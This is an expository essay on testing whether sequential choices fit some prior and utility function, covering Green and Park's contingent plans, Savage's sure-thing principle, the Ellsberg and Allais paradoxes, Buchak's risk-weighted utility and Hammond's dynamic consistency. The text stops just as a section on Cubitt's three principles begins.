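# Testing whether an agent's sequential choices fit some prior and utility function

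## The question and the terms it needs

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent that holds probabilistic beliefs, updates them by conditioning on what it observes, and takes whichever action has the highest expected utility under the updated beliefs. An outsider sees the agent's choices but not its beliefs or utilities. In a revealed-preference test of the theory, the researcher therefore looks for a prior (the agent's initial probabilities) and a utility function that would make every choice the best one available. If such a pair exists, the agent behaves as a Bayesian would, whatever its internal process. If none exists, no beliefs or tastes, however unusual, can reconcile the choices with the theory in the setting the test assumes.

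The economists Green and Park (1993), in *Bayes Contingent Plans*, give a simple example of choices that fit no prior and utility function. Someone can go to a concert, go to the opera or stay at home. She knows the concert programme but not which of two operas is on. Her first inclination is to go to the opera. The newspaper will announce which opera it is, and in either case she would then rather stay at home.

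Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, but together they conflict. Suppose staying at home is better than going out by one margin if the first opera is on, and by another margin if the second is. Before she opens the paper, she doesn't know which margin applies, but she should expect the average of the two, weighted by her probabilities for the operas. Both margins are positive, so their average is too, and staying at home was the better option before she read anything. The argument doesn't depend on how likely she thought either opera was, on how much she dislikes them, or on the concert. Green and Park call a plan consistent if, roughly, it never contains a conflict of this kind, and they base their test on that condition.

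### The terms on a small tree

Leave out the concert, and let the two operas be *Tosca* and *Fidelio*. That leaves two actions and two possible observations.

A history is the finite sequence of observations that the agent has received so far. This example has three: the empty history, before she opens the paper; the one in which she has read "Tosca"; and the one in which she has read "Fidelio". The observation tree consists of all possible histories, each branching into the histories that add one more observation. Here it is a root with two branches. If she could also ring the box office to ask who was singing, each branch would divide again.

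A contingent plan lists the action, or the set of tied actions, that the agent would choose at each history. An example is "Opera for now, opera if it is *Tosca*, home if it is *Fidelio*." The small tree has eight plans without ties, since the agent has two choices at each of three histories.

A state is a complete sequence of observations. In the small tree, the state is just the title of the opera. Green and Park let observations continue indefinitely, so their states are infinite sequences. The prior is the probability measure over states that the agent is assumed to hold before observing anything. It has full support if it gives every finite history positive probability. Conditioning on a history means discarding the states that do not begin with that history and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one.

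The last ingredient is a state-dependent utility, which assigns a number u(a, s) to each action a in each state s. The numbers may vary with the state in any way at all. Write p(s) for the prior probability of state s, and p(h) for the total probability of the states that begin with history h. The conditional expected utility of action a at h is then

U(a | h) = [ Σ p(s) · u(a, s) ] / p(h),

where the sum runs over the states that begin with h. A plan is Bayes-rationalisable if there are a full-support prior and a utility function such that, at every history, the actions in the plan are exactly the ones that maximise U.

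The word "exactly" matters because a utility function that gives every action the same value in every state makes every action a maximiser. If the chosen action only had to be among the maximisers, this function would explain any behaviour. Under the stricter definition, it explains only an agent that is indifferent between all its actions at every history.

Here is a prior and a utility function that fit the plan mentioned above.

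| | *Tosca* (probability 0.6) | *Fidelio* (probability 0.4) | Expected utility before the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the opera | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She sets out for the opera if she has to decide early (6 against 4), still goes if she reads "Tosca" (10 against 4), and stays in if she reads "Fidelio" (4 against 0). The theory allows this last choice to reverse the first, since learning something would be of little use if it could never change a decision. It does rule out switching to the same new action whatever the news is.

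### What the researcher observes

Green and Park consider an agent that reports, before its first observation and again after each one, which action it would be most inclined to take on the evidence so far. The plan consists of these reports for every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. The newspaper announces only one opera on any given evening, but the test also requires what she would have done if it had announced the other.

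Ordinary data may not include the "premature" choices this requires, which are made before the agent has the information she would normally wait for. Green's *Reconciling Some Conflicting Evidence on Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives two examples. Sherlock Holmes may be confident of solving a case conclusively, yet judge that the police should arrest the suspect at once if another crime is imminent. A surgeon who would normally wait for an X-ray may know which operation to perform if the hospital has run out of the dye it requires. Green assumes that either such emergencies happen occasionally or people can say reliably what they would do in them, and concedes that this assumption is generous.

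This assumption is easier to grant for a trained AI agent, because an experimenter can restart the same system from any history and see what it does. Researchers also have more reason to want the answer for such a system, since they cannot read its beliefs and goals directly off its parameters. They can use the test to find out whether any beliefs and goals would fit its behaviour before they know what those are.

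The plan doesn't record how likely the agent thinks *Tosca* is or how the agent ranks the actions it rejects, though a researcher might expect to need both. With the concert back on the list, for example, the choice of "opera" at the empty history doesn't show whether the concert or the sofa comes second.

A less obvious omission concerns evidence that is not a history in the tree. Green distinguishes a contingent plan from a full decision rule, which gives the agent's choice for every event. An event is a set of states that the agent might learn contains the true one. Green constructs a rule for four states, a, b, c and d. The agent has six actions: f, g and one special action for each state. If it knows the state, it takes that state's special action. It takes f if two or all four states remain possible, and g if three do.

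No prior and utility fit this rule. The agent prefers f to g given {b, c} but g to f given {a, b, c}, so g must have the higher utility in state a. But the agent prefers g to f given {b, c, d} and f to g given all four states, so f must have the higher utility in a. This contradiction uses choices at both {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, which overlap without either containing the other. Two histories in one observation tree never overlap this way, because either one extends the other or they have no state in common. Green shows that every contingent plan this rule produces on a single tree is Bayes-rationalisable, although the rule as a whole is not.

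Passing the test on one tree is therefore evidence about that tree only, and an experimenter who questions the same subject under several trees can find violations that no single tree would reveal. Green gives the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment knowing only whether the patient has "an elevated temperature" in one case, and only whether the patient has "a high fever" in another. Medical protocols normally fix which of these distinctions a doctor uses, so we would rarely see both sets of choices together outside the laboratory.

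### Existence of a prior, and uniqueness

The best-known formal defence of Bayesian decision making, Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts instead from an agent's preferences over acts, which are functions from states to consequences. These preferences cover all acts, including those the agent would never choose. Savage proves a representation theorem, which states that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability measure and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Someone who knows all the agent's preferences can therefore work out its beliefs.

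That result requires that the consequences can be specified and that each has the same utility in every state. Green and Park point out that Savage was uneasy about the first requirement, since he granted that what people usually call consequences are themselves highly uncertain. Borhani and Green (2018), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, recount that Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann both noted that the uniqueness fails without the second. Green and Park do not use consequences. Their basic terms are actions and observations, and they assign utility directly to an action in a state.

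Revealed-preference tests originated in the economic theory of the consumer. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) describes the standard set-up. The data are a finite list of purchases and the prices at which the consumer made them. They fit the theory if some utility function of the permitted kind makes each purchase the best the consumer could afford. Suppose a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, and on another day buys y when x would have cost strictly less. If she always has some use for a little more money, no utility function fits both purchases.

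Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, gives the exact condition for a whole list of purchases to fit some utility function under which every basket has a better one nearby. The list must contain no cycle of this sort, of any length. Whenever such a function fits, an increasing and concave one fits too, so purchases from ordinary budgets can never be evidence against concavity on its own.

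Borhani and Green apply the same framework to contingent plans, with the agent's evidence in the role of the budget. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the shopper's options change between purchases, while the opera-goer's options stay the same and only her evidence changes. A plan passes if some assignment of probabilities and utilities fits it. They stress that this criterion is weaker than the usual one in Bayesian decision theory, because the assignment need not be unique.

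It is far from unique, as the table above shows. We can lower the probability of *Tosca* from 0.6 to 0.2, raise the utilities under *Tosca* to 30 for going and 12 for staying in, and change those under *Fidelio* to 0 and 2. Before the paper arrives, going out is still worth 6 and staying in is still worth 4, and the choices after each announcement are the same. We can do this with any full-support prior, because probability and utility enter every comparison only as the product p(s) · u(a, s), so a change in utility can offset the change in probability. Green builds this into his definition of rationality by replacing the separate prior and utility with a single signed measure for each action, an additive function of events that can take negative values. We therefore can't tell from the complete plan of a Bayes-rationalisable agent whether she thought *Tosca* likely.

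### The assumptions of the basic setting

The agent acts once, choosing an action from a fixed finite list at some date, and the problem then ends. A contingent plan therefore describes what the agent would do if it had to act at a given point, rather than a series of moves. The action does not affect the observations, just as staying at home does not change what the newspaper prints. This setting excludes agents whose actions change what they see next.

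Utility depends on the action and the state, not on what the agent knows when it acts. Someone might like going to the opera because she does not know what is on, and lose interest once she has read the title. Her choices would match those in the opening example and would make sense, but no permitted utility function can express her taste for surprise.

Green and Park assume that whatever fixes the date of the action is independent of both the observations and the utilities, so the date carries no information about either. Without this assumption, the opera-goer could sensibly say yes to an early request and no to a late one. Suppose she has to commit herself before the paper arrives only in weeks when a famous company is in town. Being asked early is then a sign of a good performance.

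Laboratory tests face the same difficulty, because subjects form their own ideas of why the experimenter is asking. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if nothing restricts those ideas, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating. The theory becomes testable again when the design limits what subjects can suppose, which an experimenter can plausibly do by generating the information during the experiment.

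Finally, the prior must have full support. The formula for conditional expected utility divides by p(h), so it is undefined at a history of probability zero. If the definition exempted such histories, a researcher could excuse a choice that didn't fit by claiming that the agent had thought the history impossible.

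## Savage's sure-thing principle

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) tentatively gave the name "sure-thing principle" to the rule that someone who would make the same choice however an uncertain event turned out should make that choice without knowing the outcome. The opera-goer breaks this rule if she sets out for the theatre although she would stay at home whichever opera was on. Savage's example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage admitted that people can seldom settle a decision this way, but he knew of almost no other principle outside logic that they accept so readily.

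Economists and philosophers now use the name "sure-thing principle" for several statements, so whether someone's choices violate the principle can depend on which statement the speaker means.

### The informal principle, P2 and the theorem

The businessman's rule concerns what he would prefer if he knew something. Savage did not make it a postulate, because "knowing" would then have been an undefined term that needed its own postulates. He treated the rule as a loose idea and looked for formal postulates that would express it using only preferences between acts.

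The best known of these is his second postulate, P2. Take four acts whose consequences depend on the election.

| | Republican wins | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| f | trip to Rome | $100 |
| g | trip to Paris | $100 |
| f′ | trip to Rome | nothing |
| g′ | trip to Paris | nothing |

P2 requires an agent to prefer f to g if and only if the agent prefers f′ to g′. In general, the ranking of two acts must not depend on what they yield in the states where they agree.

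P2 lets Savage define preference given an event without mentioning knowledge. To find out whether someone prefers Rome to Paris given a Republican win, we attach the same consequence to both trips if the Democrat wins, and ask which act she prefers. Under P2, her answer is the same whichever common consequence we choose.

The theorem in section 2.7 of Savage's book then recovers the businessman's reasoning. It applies when the states are divided into finitely many events, exactly one of which must occur (a partition). If buying is at least as good as not buying given each event, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given at least one event, it is strictly better overall. Borhani and Green treat this theorem as Savage's formal statement of the principle. According to Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, most decision theorists use the name for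 P2.

The proof uses a mixed act of buying if the Republican wins and not buying otherwise. The businessman prefers this act to not buying, because the two agree if the Democrat wins and he prefers buying given a Republican win. He prefers buying outright to the mixed act, because those two agree if the Republican wins and he prefers buying given a Democratic win. Preferences are transitive, so he prefers buying to not buying. The common part is "don't buy" in the first comparison and "buy" in the second, and P2 ensures that his conditional preferences don't depend on the common part. Each further event adds one comparison, so the argument covers any finite partition but not, by itself, an infinite one.

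Savage proved only that P2 implies the theorem. Baccelli and Hartmann also prove the converse, assuming that preferences are complete and transitive. They count someone as preferring f to g given an event if she prefers f to g when both acts have one particular common consequence outside that event. If she prefers f to g in the table, then she prefers Rome given a Republican win, with $100 as the common consequence. Given a Democratic win, f′ and g′ are identical. The partition condition therefore implies that she prefers f′ to g′, as P2 requires.

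The converse fails if conditional preference has to hold for every common consequence, as *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (Liu 2017) defines it. Liu's counterexample fits someone who will get a mug or a pen, depending on a coin toss, and who mainly wants to know in advance which it will be. She prefers a mug on heads if tails brings a mug, and a pen on heads if tails brings a pen, which violates P2. But on Liu's definition she has no preference between mug and pen given heads, because which one she prefers depends on what tails brings. She therefore doesn't violate the businessman's rule, since it never applies to her.

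Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, work with a different weakening, which they call decomposability. If switching from act a to act b in the event alone would be no improvement, and switching outside the event alone would be none either, then switching everywhere is no improvement. Their investor ranks her options in this order:

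1. a wind farm whoever wins
2. a nuclear reactor if the Republican wins and a wind farm otherwise
3. a reactor whoever wins
4. a wind farm if the Republican wins and a reactor otherwise

If the Republican wins, she prefers the wind farm when she would have had a wind farm under the Democrat, and the reactor when she would have had a reactor under the Democrat. This ranking violates P2 but satisfies decomposability. P2 therefore implies the businessman's rule under all these definitions of conditional preference, but the rule implies P2 only when a single common consequence is enough to establish the preference.

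Savage also used the principle to motivate another postulate, P3, under which learning that an event has occurred cannot reverse a preference between consequences. He considers a person who buys a bathing suit rather than a tennis racket before a picnic, but would prefer the racket if they learned that there would be no water nearby. Savage reconciles this case with P3 by treating the purchases as acts, whose consequences are things like a swim with friends. Green and Park don't need to redescribe the choice this way because they let the utility of an action vary with the state. As Baccelli and Hartmann note, expected utility with state-dependent tastes satisfies P2 but can violate P3, so only P2 carries over to the test of contingent plans.

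### Ties and impossible events

The businessman's rule has a weak and a strict form. In the weak form, if a person would not prefer f to g knowing that B obtains, and would not prefer f to g knowing that B does not obtain, then he does not prefer f to g. In the strict form, if he would also definitely prefer g to f knowing that B obtains, and he does not regard B as virtually impossible, then he definitely prefers g to f.

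Suppose that staying at home beats going to the opera by 2 units of utility if the opera is *Tosca* and ties with it if the opera is *Fidelio*. If *Tosca* has probability 0.6, staying at home is better by 1.2 units in expectation before the paper arrives. If *Tosca* had probability zero, the two options would tie. The strict form therefore needs its proviso, which a full-support prior always meets.

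Within Savage's system, the weak form implies the strict one when applied to all acts, but a contingent plan covers too few acts for this implication to hold. For example, an opera-goer might strictly prefer to stay at home after reading "*Tosca*", but be indifferent after reading "*Fidelio*" and before reading either. She satisfies the weak form, yet no full-support prior fits her plan, because any such prior would give staying at home a higher expected utility beforehand.

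Ties can also make choices appear to violate the principle. Someone who is indifferent at every history might say "opera" now and "home" after learning either title, by picking at random. These choices would look irrational if the record listed only one action each time, but not if it listed all the tied actions.

### When the events overlap or leave something out

Suppose an opera-goer thinks tonight's opera is equally likely to be *Tosca*, *Fidelio* or *Carmen*. For her, going out is better than staying at home by 3 units of utility if it is *Fidelio*, and worse by 2 if it is either of the others. If she learns only that it is *Tosca* or *Fidelio*, going out is better by 0.5 on average. The same holds if she learns only that it is *Fidelio* or *Carmen*. At least one of these reports must be true, and she would go out on either, but before she learns anything, going out is worse by a third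 of a unit on average. This happens because both events include *Fidelio*, so reasoning from the two together counts the gain from *Fidelio* twice.

The events must also cover every possibility. If she would go out for *Tosca* and for *Fidelio* but the performance might be cancelled, a long enough journey could make staying at home the better choice.

### When the act changes the event

In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl (2016) recounts the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's variation on the businessman example. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would improve the chances of the Democrat, who he thinks would be a disaster for the city. He would be glad to buy after the election, whoever had won, but could still have good reason not to buy before it.

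Suppose a drug improves survival both in patients who develop severe inflammation and in those who don't, but also makes severe inflammation more common.

| | Survival with severe inflammation | Survival without it | Chance of severe inflammation | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 50% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| No drug | 40% | 90% | 10% | 85% |

A doctor who considered the cases with and without inflammation separately would prefer the drug in each and prescribe it, and more of her patients would die. If the drug left the chance of inflammation at 10%, overall survival with the drug would be 90.5%, and the sure-thing reasoning would be sound. Expected utility is an average over events weighted by their probabilities, so an option that is better in every event is guaranteed the better average only if the probabilities are the same under both options.

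Jeffrey proposed restricting the principle to cases where states are independent of acts. Pearl considers this too restrictive, because it would also exclude harmless correlations, as when patients of one sex are more likely to seek treatment. He requires only that the choice of act not cause a change in the event's probability. He writes this as P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)) for an event B and acts f and g, where "do" marks a deliberately performed act.

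In Savage's formal theory, an act assigns consequences to states and cannot change how likely the states are. Green and Park likewise assume that the agent's action does not affect what it observes. Anyone applying either theory still has to check that its assumption holds in the case at hand.

### The Ellsberg urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. There are four bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

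| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In each pair the two bets pay the same on yellow, and the pairs differ only in that payment, so the reversal violates P2. No probabilities can fit these choices either, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that black is more likely than red.

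The usual defence is that she has good evidence about red but almost none about black or yellow separately, and that she need not invent a precise probability for either. This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. One formal version, maxmin expected utility, gives the agent a set of probability measures and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. If she allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 1/3 on red or yellow and 2/3 on black or yellow, so she prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow.

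Critics reply that these preferences cause trouble when information arrives in stages. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, both pairs of bets reduce to red against black, and it is hard to see why she should choose red in one pair and black in the other. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, answers that the critics assume she expects to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow. If she thinks she may also learn nothing, her choice beforehand must cover that case too, and need not match what she would choose on learning that the ball isn't yellow. If she does expect exactly this news, Hill proves that consistency limits her to sets of probabilities that don't produce the Ellsberg pattern. His defence is weaker in a laboratory, where an experimenter can tell subjects exactly what they will learn and see whether the pattern persists.

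### The Allais gambles

The other famous violation occurs in gambles devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Ambiguity cannot explain it, because Allais gave all the probabilities. Savage describes the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
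| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk a certain fortune. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is much bigger. If U is utility and "nothing" has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.11 · U($500,000) to exceed 0.10 · U($2,500,000), and the second requires the reverse.

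Savage himself had both preferences when he first saw the example. Then he drew up the table and saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either choice. The two choices are the same on the other eleven tickets, so he considered which gamble he preferred on those tickets and reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4. He compared his mistake to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a new car because the difference seems trifling, although he would never spend that much on a radio for a car he already owned. But he also held that anyone who keeps the original preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

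The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such people. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent has an attitude to risk in addition to probabilities and utilities, and may give more weight to what happens in the worse states. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, …, xₙ in order from worst to best,

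REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xⱼ) · [u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from j = 2 to n. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p².

If $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 2, Rhoda values Gamble 1 at 1 and Gamble 2 at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. She values Gamble 3 at 0.11² = 0.0121 and Gamble 4 at 0.1² · 2 = 0.02. By following a definite rule, she therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which are the Allais preferences.

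The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that expected utility theory can account for Rhoda's preferences if we describe outcomes more finely, for instance by counting "nothing, after a near-certain fortune" as different from plain "nothing". Buchak had warned that without limits on such redescription, we could attribute any probabilities to the agent. She grants that Pettigrew's method avoids this, but objects that its utilities mean little, because just moving the zero point of Rhoda's original utilities can change how the method ranks the finely described outcomes.

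Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that violating the principle leads to bad decisions when choices come in sequence. In particular, it can lead an agent to adopt a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy has a better outcome in every state. For example, suppose Rhoda will hear whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven before she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2. If it is, the gamble for $2,500,000 is worth (10/11)² · 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the safe $500,000, so she will gamble. If she foresees this, she will regard leaving the choice open as equivalent to taking Gamble 2, and will pay a small fee to commit to Gamble 1. She then gets $500,000 less the fee whichever ticket wins, though she could have had the full $500,000 by not paying and then taking the safe option.

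Buchak maintains that agents like Rhoda are rational over time, whether they foresee their later choices in this way or resolutely keep to a plan. A resolute Rhoda pays no fee and takes the $500,000, but she must turn down a gamble she would prefer at that moment. Buchak's defence is therefore least convincing for an agent that evaluates its options afresh after each observation. Briggs adds that agents like Rhoda lose a useful way of simplifying decisions, since the value of one part of a gamble depends on the rest of it. Buchak thinks they can still simplify in natural ways, but accepts that her theory has drawbacks.

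### What a contingent plan can reveal

P2 applies to every act, including mixtures such as "Rome if the Republican wins, $100 if the Democrat does". A contingent plan covers only a short fixed list of actions, and a researcher cannot combine parts of these actions to test P2 directly. Savage shows that a person who prefers g to f given B, in his sense, would plan to take g if B occurs. Predicting what she does when she learns B requires the further assumption of dynamic consistency, which is that she would carry out the plan.

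Some violations of P2 nevertheless appear in a plan. Suppose the actions are bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and the first pays an extra $1 whatever the colour. Someone who judges each bet by its worst-case expected payoff, both before and after hearing whether the ball is yellow, starts by choosing "black or yellow" but switches whatever she hears, which is the same conflict as the opera-goer's. She switches for the extra dollar if the ball is yellow, and because she prefers red to black if it isn't.

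With more than two actions, a plan may not reveal a violation of the sure-thing principle, because it shows only that the action chosen at each history is at least as good as each of the others. Suppose that after "*Tosca*" the opera-goer likes the opera best, then the concert, then staying at home, and that after "*Fidelio*" she likes the concert best. She prefers the concert to staying at home in both cases, so by the sure-thing principle she should not choose to stay at home before the paper arrives. If she does, her plan is "home now, opera if it is *Tosca*, concert if it is *Fidelio*", which does not show how she ranked the concert against staying at home after "*Tosca*". A Bayesian who thinks the two titles equally likely could have the same plan if staying at home is worth 6 to her in either case, the opera is worth 10 under *Tosca* and 0 under *Fidelio*, and the concert is worth 0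 under *Tosca* and 10 under *Fidelio*.

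## Hammond's dynamic consistency in decision trees

Savage's postulates concern what an agent prefers at one moment, so they don't settle what it will do after it has learned something. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond started instead with behaviour in sequences of choices. From a few conditions on that behaviour, he derived a ranking of the options, the independence axiom of expected utility theory and a version of the sure-thing principle. Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that research on inconsistent sequences of choices had begun with people whose tastes change over time in situations without risk.

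### The trees and the premises

A decision tree in Hammond's sense is a finite diagram that branches at three kinds of node. At a decision node, the agent chooses a branch. At a chance node, a random process with known probabilities, such as a coin toss, selects one. At an event node, the branch depends on something for which the agent has no given probability, such as which opera is on tonight. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence.

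A behaviour rule lists the branches that the agent finds acceptable at each decision node. The list may include several branches for a node, but it must include at least one.

Hammond requires the rule to cover every possible finite tree built from the given consequences, a condition he calls an unrestricted domain. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he argues that a complete theory should be able to handle even entirely hypothetical decision problems.

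Hammond also requires behaviour to be consistent in subtrees. If we cut a tree just before one of its nodes, the part beyond the cut is itself a decision tree. The rule must accept the same branches in this smaller tree as it accepted at the same nodes of the larger one. Hammond often calls this condition dynamic consistency, although it doesn't involve plans. He considers it almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached a node faces only what remains of the tree. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he points out that even a naive agent satisfies it. Such an agent makes plans without foreseeing that its tastes will change, and then abandons those plans.

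The remaining premise, consequentialism, is much more demanding. Each strategy for moving through a tree results in a consequence or a lottery over consequences. The feasible set contains the results of all available strategies, and the choice set contains the results of the strategies that the rule accepts. Consequentialism requires any two trees with the same feasible set to have the same choice set. The results the agent accepts therefore must not depend on the shape of the tree, for example on whether the agent chooses among three options at once or in two successive decisions.

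### Deriving an ordering

Suppose an agent would choose the opera over a concert, the concert over staying home, and staying home over the opera. Three trees, in which each dot is a decision, show why Hammond's premises exclude this cycle.

```
Tree 1   ●──┬── opera
            └── ●──┬── concert
                   └── home

Tree 2   ●──┬── concert
            └── ●──┬── home
                   └── opera

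Tree 3   ●──┬── home
            └── ●──┬── opera
                   └── concert
```

In Tree 1, the later decision is between the concert and home. By subtree consistency, the agent decides as it would if those had been its only options from the start, so it takes the concert and never ends up at home. By the same reasoning, it never ends up at the opera in Tree 2 or at the concert in Tree 3. But all three trees have the same feasible set, so by consequentialism they have the same choice set. That set can't contain any of the three options, which contradicts the requirement that the rule always accept something.

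A similar argument covers ties. The relation a R b means that the agent finds a acceptable when it chooses between a and b alone. The agent must accept at least one of the two, so R is complete. To show that R is transitive, suppose that a R b and b R c, and consider the choice set for all three options.

- If c is in the choice set, b is too. Put b and c together in a later decision. The agent can reach c acceptably only if it accepts the branch leading to that decision, and once there it also accepts b.
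- If b is in the choice set, a is too, by the same argument with a and b in the later decision.
- The choice set isn't empty, so it must contain a. Now put a and c together in the later decision. The agent can reach a acceptably only if it accepts a when the alternative is c, so a R c.

### Deriving independence and the sure-thing principle

In the next tree, the circle is a chance node, and L, M and N are lotteries.

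```
○──┬── probability α ─────── ●──┬── L
   │                            └── M
   └── probability 1 − α ─── N
```

The tree has two strategies. One results in αL + (1 − α)N, the lottery that leads to L with probability α and to N otherwise. The other results in αM + (1 − α)N. By subtree consistency, the agent accepts L at the decision node exactly when L R M. By consequentialism, it must make the same choice if someone offers it the two combined lotteries outright. Therefore

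αL + (1 − α)N R αM + (1 − α)N if and only if L R M.

This is the independence axiom. Neither N nor the size of α affects the ranking, which is why Hammond's premises exclude the Allais preferences.

The argument for the sure-thing principle uses an event node in place of the chance node, so that the agent chooses between L and M if event E occurs and receives N if it doesn't. The two strategies result in the acts "L if E, N otherwise" and "M if E, N otherwise". By the same reasoning, the agent ranks these acts as it ranks L and M when it knows that E has occurred. That ranking doesn't depend on N, so P2 follows, which rules out the Ellsberg preferences.

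Hammond's version is stronger than P2 because it connects the agent's ranking of acts beforehand with what it does after learning E. It also means the agent can't treat any event as impossible. If the agent strictly prefers L to M after learning E, it must strictly prefer the act containing L beforehand, which it wouldn't do if it gave E no weight.

### Why Hammond excludes zero probabilities

Every branch from a chance node in these trees has positive probability. If a branch had probability zero, a decision on it would not affect the overall probabilities of the consequences, so an agent that judged its options by those probabilities would accept every option. By subtree consistency, it would also have to accept every option when the same decision stood alone. Since we could put any decision on such a branch, the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries.

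Hammond thinks this restriction does little harm in problems with a single agent, where we can remove the branches that never occur. It causes more difficulty in game theory, because to check that a set of strategies is an equilibrium, we have to ask how the other players would respond if one of them deviated, and in equilibrium this has probability zero. Hammond therefore gives such branches infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. He adds an axiom under which infinitesimal differences can break ties but never reverse a strict preference. With continuity for ordinary probabilities, the agent then compares ordinary expected utilities first and considers the infinitesimal terms only if these are equal.

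### What continuity and state independence add

An ordering that satisfies independence need not correspond to any utility function. Imagine a doctor who always prefers the treatment with the lower risk of death, and compares the chances of full and partial recovery only when those risks are equal. She prefers a treatment with a 10% chance of death and otherwise partial recovery to one with a 10.001% chance of death and otherwise full recovery. She would still prefer it if the difference in risk were a million times smaller, but would switch if the risks were equal. No utility function can represent these preferences, because any finite advantage of full over partial recovery would outweigh a small enough extra risk of death.

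Hammond excludes such preferences with a continuity condition. If an option remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach certain positive values, it must also be acceptable at those values. When the agent knows all the probabilities, the premises and continuity together imply that it maximises expected utility.

When the tree contains event nodes, a further step is necessary. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, shows that, provided each state has at least three consequences that the agent ranks strictly, the agent given event E maximises

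V(L) = Σ Σ L(y | s) · v(s, y),

where the sums run over the states s in E and the consequences y, and L(y | s) is the probability that L results in y in state s. The function v combines how likely a state is with how much the agent cares about consequences in that state. As in the test of contingent plans, behaviour alone doesn't reveal how to separate the two factors.

State independence makes the separation possible. It requires the agent to rank lotteries over consequences the same way in every state. Then v(s, y) must have the form c(s) + r(s) · u(y), with a single utility function u and a positive number r(s) for each state. The probability of a state is its r(s) divided by the sum of r over all states. For example, if receiving $100 instead of nothing adds 6 to v when the opera is *Tosca* and 4 when it is *Fidelio*, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

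Hammond relaxes this condition for cases such as fatal accidents, where some consequences are possible only in some states. The agent then needs one overall ranking of lotteries over all the consequences, and its ranking in each state must agree with the overall ranking.

### Prerationality

In the 2022 paper, Hammond also starts the argument from preferences between pairs of lotteries, with a separate set of preferences for each event that the agent may know has occurred. If the agent strictly prefers one lottery in a pair, the other is regrettable. The preferences are prerational if there is a behaviour rule that, in every finite tree, can be explained as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and his strict form of the sure-thing principle.

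A predictably regrettable consequence results from a mistake the agent could have recognised in advance, like that of Savage's car buyer who overpays for a radio. Losing a sensible bet doesn't count. Hammond developed the idea partly in response to the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who proposed calling behaviour irrational if the person would want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that standard, people who keep their Ellsberg preferences after seeing the analysis are rational. Hammond argues that rationality should depend on regret about consequences rather than regret about axioms. But his theorem will persuade those people only if they accept that the same feasible consequences call for the same choice in every tree, which many defenders of such preferences deny.

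Hammond also distinguishes behaviour from plans. The agent may make a new plan at each node, and only the first move of its latest plan takes effect. He grants that an agent's successive plans typically conflict, but considers this irrelevant because its behaviour is consistent by construction. An agent can therefore satisfy his subtree condition while repeatedly failing to do what it planned.

### Cubitt's three principles

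The economist Robin Cubitt separated the assumptions about plans from the others. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows him in using three principles, which are easiest to see in the tree with L, M and N.

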